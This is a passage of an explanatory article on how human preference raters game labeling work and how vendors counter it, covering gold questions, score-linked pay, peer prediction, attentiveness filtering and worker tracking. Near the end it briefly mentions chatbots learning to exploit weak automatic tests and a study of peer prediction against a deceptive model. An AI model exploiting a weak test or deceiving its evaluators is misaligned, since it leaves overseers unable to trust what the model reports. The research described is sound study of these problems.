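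Google told the Guardian that raters' judgments don't directly affect its models. If so, gamed ratings at GlobalLogic wouldn't pass through a reward model. They could still have an indirect effect if Google uses them to decide which version of a model to release, since raters who favor length would make a wordier version look better. The damage should be smaller, because choosing among a handful of versions gives far fewer chances to select for flaws in the ratings than scoring millions of answers during training. Google's statement covers only Google, which has an interest in playing down its raters' complaints, and it doesn't describe how the company uses the ratings.

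Nobody has publicly traced a fault in a released model to raters gaming their metrics. The suggestion that spam from Scale AI contributed to errors in Google's search summaries remains speculation. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. That was a mistake in how the company used feedback, and it could have happened with honest raters.

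Gamed labels could explain the wordiness and flattery in today's chatbots, but so could honest preferences, deliberate design and ordinary overoptimization. To separate these causes, a developer would have to identify the suspect labels, replace them with careful judgments of the same pairs, and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. Outsiders can't do this because the labels and the records of who made them are private.

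## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Developers can't reliably find gamed labels once they are in a dataset, so vendors try to stop gaming earlier by testing raters, paying them differently, monitoring them or changing their tasks. The best remedy depends on the kind of gaming, because a check that catches random clicking may miss copying.

### How many gold questions does it take?

A vendor needs about 30 gold questions to tell a rater who is right 75% of the time from one who guesses between two answers. With a pass mark of 20, 5% of guessers pass and about 10% of the good raters fail. If gold questions make up 5% of the work, a rater has to finish 600 tasks before the vendor has 30 results. At 15 minutes a task, that takes 150 hours, and many projects end sooner. Raising the share to 20% cuts the wait to under 38 hours, but the vendor then spends a fifth of its budget on testing.

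Clearer questions allow a shorter test. If careful raters get 95% of the gold questions right, eight questions with a pass mark of seven are enough, because fewer than 4% of coin-flippers pass and fewer than 6% of careful raters fail.

It is much harder to catch a rater who is careless only some of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater whose labels an expert checks:

match rate with the expert = (1 + c × s) / 2

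Here s is the share of tasks the rater does carefully, guessing on the rest. c is close to 1 when careful people and the expert nearly always pick the same answer, and close to 0 when a pair could go either way. If each picks the more popular answer 95% of the time, c is 0.81, and it takes about 150 checked labels to catch a rater who guesses on a fifth of her tasks, with the same error rates as in the 30-question test. If each picks it only 75% of the time, c is 0.25 and it takes more than 3,000.

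The paper calculates that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of four real preference datasets. Having an expert check several hundred of a rater's 1,000 weekly labels would save little work over having the expert do the labeling, and the expert's work would also need checking.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose using a reward model to find clear questions to serve as gold questions. The vendor picks the pairs of answers for which the model's predictions of people's preferences are most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded choice in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions. Gold questions should also look like ordinary tasks, so that raters can't treat them differently.

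The test used 90 raters on Prolific, who each judged which of two replies was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions. Half of the raters saw these two pairs unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response. Raters who got both gold questions right earned a bonus of half the base pay.

With the ordinary-looking questions, raters who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was only about four points wider with the ordinary-looking questions, a difference that chance could easily produce with 45 raters per version and seven pairs each. The seven pairs had fairly clear answers, so the result may not hold for close ones. Every rater could earn the bonus, so we can't tell whether it made anyone more careful.

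Choosing questions this way also makes them easy for machines. The reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99% on both gold questions in the trial. A rater who copies a chatbot that gets 95% of such questions right will pass the eight-question test as often as a careful rater. Experts could write questions that chatbots get wrong, but they would have to replace them whenever the chatbots improved. They need a supply of new questions anyway, because raters can pool what they have seen and work out which questions are tests.

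### Bonuses for passing, or pay that follows the score

Raters can also learn from a pass mark how much care they need to take. If a rater is right 75% of the time when careful and 50% when guessing, then guessing on 12% of her tasks lowers her accuracy to 72%. On the 30-question test, her chance of passing drops from 89% to about 80%. On a 300-question test with a pass mark of 200, it drops only from nearly 100% to 98%, so she risks almost nothing by guessing. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters reason this way, their accuracy falls toward the pass mark as the test gets longer. The vendor therefore has to raise the mark as it adds questions.

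When pay rises with the score, any drop in the score lowers a rater's pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this proportional pay with an all-or-nothing bonus, measuring how far each falls short of what a vendor could achieve if it could see raters' care directly. If the vendor checks n labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. To halve the shortfall, a vendor that checks 100 labels would have to check about 320 under the bonus and 200 under proportional pay.

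Both results assume that raters dislike uncertain pay. For raters who don't mind risk, even one checked label would be enough in theory. Liu and colleagues point out that a pass mark has an advantage too, because it lets the vendor hold raters to a definite minimum standard.

In the earlier audit example, a task paid $5 and took 15 minutes with care or 5 without. Suppose careful raters get 95% of gold questions right and careless ones 50%. The vendor could pay $1.67 per task for a score of 50% and add 7.4 cents for each further percentage point, reaching $5 at 95%. Careful and careless raters would then both earn $20 an hour, so a slightly steeper scale would make careful work pay more per hour. Careful work would still cost the vendor about $5 per task, plus the cost of the gold questions.

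The rater would carry more of the risk. If her score is based on 20 gold questions, one unlucky mistake costs her 37 cents on every task, or 7% of her pay. Neither paper tested such a pay scale on people, although the proofreading experiment by Ho, Suri and colleagues suggests raters respond when they believe their pay depends on quality.

### Paying only for agreement above chance

Peer prediction is a way of paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's, without an answer key. The simplest version pays for matching answers, which rewards raters who all give the same one. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove that reward by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

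reward = A − B

B = f₁ × f₂ + (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)

A is 1 if the two raters give the same label on a task they share, and 0 if they don't. The vendor calculates B from tasks the two raters didn't share. If raters choose between a left and a right answer, f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of those tasks on which each rater chose the left one.

Suppose two raters always choose left. They match on every task they share, so A is 1, but B is also 1 because they choose left on all their other tasks, and they earn nothing. Two careful raters who are each right 75% of the time match on 62.5% of pairs, so A is 0.625. If each chooses left half the time, B is 0.5, and they earn 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125 on average. The vendor multiplies this by an amount large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

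The table gives the formula's results for several kinds of rater, assuming the better answer and the longer answer each appear on the left half the time. As in the earlier example, the copiers use a language model that is right 70% of the time.

| Pair of raters | Same label on a shared task | Expected by chance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 62.5% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Both always choose left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
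| Both click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both copy the same model | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| One careful, one copier | 60% | 50% | 0.1 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, no rater can earn more by doing otherwise, and that no other stable pattern of behavior pays raters more. But they assume that a rater who makes no effort can do no better than toss a coin, and that raters don't collude. Answer length breaks the first assumption, because it varies from pair to pair and is visible at a glance. The vendor could remove the reward for always choosing the longer answer by recording choices as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "left" and "right", but raters could still choose by headings or friendliness.

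A language model violates the same assumption. In the earlier group of six careful raters and four copiers, the copiers would earn an average of 0.23 per task and the careful raters 0.11.

The rule can also penalize honest raters with unusual tastes. A rater who prefers short answers when 80% of her colleagues prefer long ones would score −0.3 on average, so she would earn more by clicking at random. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the rule for tasks that have a right answer, even if the vendor doesn't know it.

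Luck affects pay a lot over short periods. After 20 tasks, about one careful rater in six would have matched her peers on ten or fewer and earned nothing. It may also be hard to explain to raters why agreeing with a colleague only sometimes earns them money. In the Halloween candy experiment, elaborate payment rules didn't make people honest.

### Subtracting the chatbot's answer

Zhang and colleagues extend the same idea to copying. The vendor asks a language model to label the tasks, groups them by the model's answer, and calculates chance agreement within each group.

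Suppose the vendor uses the same model as the copiers and gets the same answers. On tasks where the model chose left, every copier chose left, so they always match. But they would match just as often if the vendor compared their answers to different tasks from this set, so they earn nothing. Two careful raters still match 62.5% of the time, against 52% expected by chance, and earn the difference, 0.105. A careful rater paired with a copier earns nothing. In the group of ten, careful raters would now average about 0.06 and copiers zero.

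To test the method, Zhang and colleagues took 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labeled by four people, and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. The new method ranked a real rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four older methods. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the older methods scored 45% or less, so they ranked cheats above real raters more often than not. The new method's equivalent figure was 77%.

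Labels from the vendor's own model cost little, and labeling half the tasks was usually enough to beat the older peer-prediction rule. But the method depends on guessing which model the raters use. When the vendor's model differed from the copiers', the copied answers often stayed correlated with people's answers in ways the score couldn't remove. Even two separate sets of answers from the same model kept some of that correlation. A vendor in 2026 would have to allow for dozens of models, and for raters who copy only some of their answers or blend a model's opinion with their own. Zhang and colleagues prove that blending can benefit the rater if the vendor's labels don't capture everything the copied answers have in common.

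Some researchers now apply peer prediction to language models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train models without a stronger judge. Its proofs cover a single deceptive participant, and it leaves collusion as an open problem.

### Estimating care from the labels themselves

Instead of changing the pay, a developer can collect all the labels and then drop the people who seem to have been careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed such a method for unpaid users who occasionally see two answers in a chatbot and click the better one. A developer can't give these users gold questions, because they write their own prompts. The method has four steps:

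1. For each prompt, the developer generates one answer with a stronger model and one with a weaker model.
2. It records how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. An attentive user should do so more often than a careless one, who picks each model half the time.
3. It starts with a guess about how attentive users are in general, estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, uses those estimates to improve the general guess, and repeats until the numbers settle.
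4. It discards the least attentive users' labels and trains on the rest.

The second step uses the formula

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + a × (m − ½)

where a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and m is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's answer. If m is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. The developer needs to know m, because someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with m at 60%, or barely attentive with m at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate it. If m is the same for everyone and they all label equally many pairs, the ranking simply follows how often each person picked the stronger model.

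Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each making 50 comparisons. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the careless ones from coin flips. Cai and Li dropped the least attentive 20% of users and trained a chatbot on the remaining labels. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the original chatbot, depending on which models had written the answers.

| m, for the two models | All labels | After filtering | With users' true attentiveness known |
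|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

With a different mix of attentive and careless users, filtering raised the win rate from 63% to 67%. On a second set of prompts, filtering raised it from 67% to 73% with one mix and from 67% to 68% with the other.

The method could also suit paid raters, because every comparison serves as a weak gold question. When m is 74%, it takes about 30 comparisons to tell an attentive rater from one who answers at random. The gold-question test needs about as many gold questions, but a rater has to complete 600 tasks to answer that many, instead of 30. The drawback is that half of the answers come from a weaker model, and Cai and Li warn that answers from a very weak model make poor training material.

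All of the simulated carelessness was random, which is the least harmful kind. A rater who copies a chatbot will probably pick the stronger model's answers quite often, and so will one who always picks the longer answer, if the stronger model writes longer ones. A rater who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look careless and lose influence.

### Does watching raters improve labels?

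Some vendors record how raters work as well as what they submit. In October 2026, noyb filed complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about such tracking on Scale AI's platform Outlier. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* reports more than 900,000 people on the platform.

Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the complaints. In them, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, and that the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replaying a whole work session. Raters also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. noyb calls these checks invasive and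 says the platform repeats them without explanation. It wants regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how the company assigns tasks.

Scale AI rejects the allegations and points to its disclosures and contributors' consent. Neither settles whether the tracking is lawful or proportionate, particularly if raters who refuse it can't work.

No published study seems to compare labels from tracked and untracked raters. Tracking could plausibly help against some shortcuts. In the crowdwork experiments on medical summaries, records of pasting helped researchers identify machine-written text. A session replay might also show that a rater chose an answer before she could have read it. But she could photograph the two answers with her phone, ask a chatbot which is better, and wait a plausible reading time before clicking its choice. The recording would then show the wait and no other open window.

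Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also suggests that raters have a reason to move the mouse if a vendor treats movement as evidence of work. A careful rater who reads a long answer without touching anything may look idle, while a careless one who scrolls up and down looks busy. The vendor gets more mouse movement, but not necessarily better judgment. Reviewing the recordings takes time too. Software can flag suspicious sessions instead, but raters will then try to learn what triggers a flag.

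Identity checks are easier to justify because people buy and sell accounts, but a vendor could check identities without recording every keystroke. Other tracking seems unrelated to quality. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports noyb's allegation that tracking pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. Companies normally use such pixels to measure and target advertising.

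### Changing the job

A vendor can also make careful work easier or worth more to the rater. Nobody appears to have tested the changes below on preference labels, so their effects are predictions based on the earlier examples.

Longer time limits are the most direct remedy for rushed fact-checking. If a careful comparison takes six minutes and the limit is five, adding a minute raises the cost of each label by 20%. Spending the same money on 20% more labels at the five-minute limit would not correct the error if rushed raters favor confident answers, because the extra labels would have the same bias.

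Steadier work gives raters more to lose. In the audit example, a rater who expected only one more week on a project had $100 at stake and could profit from shortcuts. An eight-week guarantee would raise that to $800 at the start, though it would fall back to $100 in the last week. If the customer canceled after two weeks, the vendor would owe each rater another $2,400. Letting raters carry a good record from one project to the next would be cheaper, and would give them a reason to stay careful as a project ends.

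Letting raters record doubt turns some guesses into useful information. In the earlier example of a close pair, guessing on 40% of tasks raised the number of labels needed from about 780 to 2,180. If raters marked those guesses as "can't tell", the vendor could set them aside and need only 1,300 tasks.

Raters will use a "can't tell" button honestly only if the pay is right. If it pays nothing, they will guess, and if it pays the full rate, some will press it constantly. On gold questions, the vendor could pay $1 for a right answer, 60 cents for "can't tell" and nothing for a wrong answer. A rater trying to maximize her average pay would then admit doubt whenever she was less than 60% sure. The vendor would also have to accept honest doubt on other questions, since raters would go back to guessing if reviewers marked it down.

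### Allowing AI help under rules

Bans on AI use seem to work only partly, so a vendor could instead allow AI tools and specify what raters must still do themselves.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the company Skywork AI that did this. Language models first prepared notes on each pair of answers, including the task type, how objective the choice was, which qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for judging that pair. Raters could then use search engines, leading chatbots and specialized models. They had to search the web when a task required fact-checking and have a model run any code whose correctness was in question. The protocol required raters to make the final judgment themselves rather than leave it to a language model.

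To compare three ways of working, the researchers had the same raters label three similar sets of pairs, then added each set to a reward model's training data. The scores are averages over several tests of reward models.

| What raters had | Reward model's score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the prepared notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
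| The full protocol with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the raters relabeled the three sets, reward models trained on them already differed in score by up to 0.6 points. The benefit of the notes alone is therefore uncertain, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for that difference to explain. Part of the gain may come from practice, if raters used the full protocol last. Several of the tests also measure whether a reward model recognizes correct answers, and search and code execution should help raters most with judging correctness. The result is much weaker evidence about the protocol's effect on judgments of tone or taste.

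Liu and colleagues don't report what the protocol cost per label or how they checked that raters followed it. A rater in a hurry could still ask a chatbot for its verdict and submit it as her own, and she would now have a legitimate reason to keep the chatbot open. But raters no longer need to hide their chatbot use, so the vendor can supply the tools and record what raters ask. It could also require raters to make a provisional choice before seeing any AI opinion, then check how often they change it. A rater who always switches to the model's answer adds little, even if she follows the rules.

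### How much human judgment is left to game?

The most drastic remedy is to replace human raters. For code and mathematics, developers can reward answers that pass automatic tests. For other tasks, a language model can compare the answers, although it may favor answers like its own. Either approach cuts the cost of each judgment, but someone still has to write the tests or check whether the model judges well. A chatbot can also learn to exploit a weak test.

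No major developer has published the share of its training signal that still comes from people, but Skywork's data give one indication. The company trained its reward models on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. The stage involving human raters produced about one million pairs, many of them labeled by language models. In the second stage, language models and reward models did all the selecting and relabeling. At most about one pair in 26 therefore carried a label from Skywork's own raters.

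People had more influence than that share suggests. The team tested versions of the reward model against their labels, and also gave those labels as worked examples to the language models that labeled similar pairs. The team trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels and used it to decide which machine-labeled pairs to keep. In one round, adding data that language models had filtered without human guidance raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while adding human-filtered data raised it by 2.3. The language models of 2026 are far better than the ones in that experiment, so the gap may have narrowed. The team's eight-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

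At large developers, too, machines probably produce most individual labels, and people supply rubrics, gold answers and evaluations. These developers still buy a great deal of human work, as the growth in Mercor's payments to contractors suggests. That growth doesn't show what share of training data people produce, because machine-made data may have grown even faster.

The remaining human work is also open to gaming. An expert paid for each accepted rubric can ask a chatbot to draft one and fix only the parts a reviewer is likely to question. If a language model reviews the rubrics, the expert can try several versions on a similar model until one passes. A rater who evaluates finished models can still choose the longer answer every time. These shortcuts now do more damage, because one bad rubric can misgrade thousands of answers and one wrong gold answer can penalize every rater who gets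 the question right.

But careful checking also becomes more affordable when one rubric grades many answers. If a rubric will grade 10,000 answers, paying a second expert $100 to check it without seeing the first reviewer's verdict adds one cent per answer. Paying the same expert to check a single preference label would cost many times what the label is worth.
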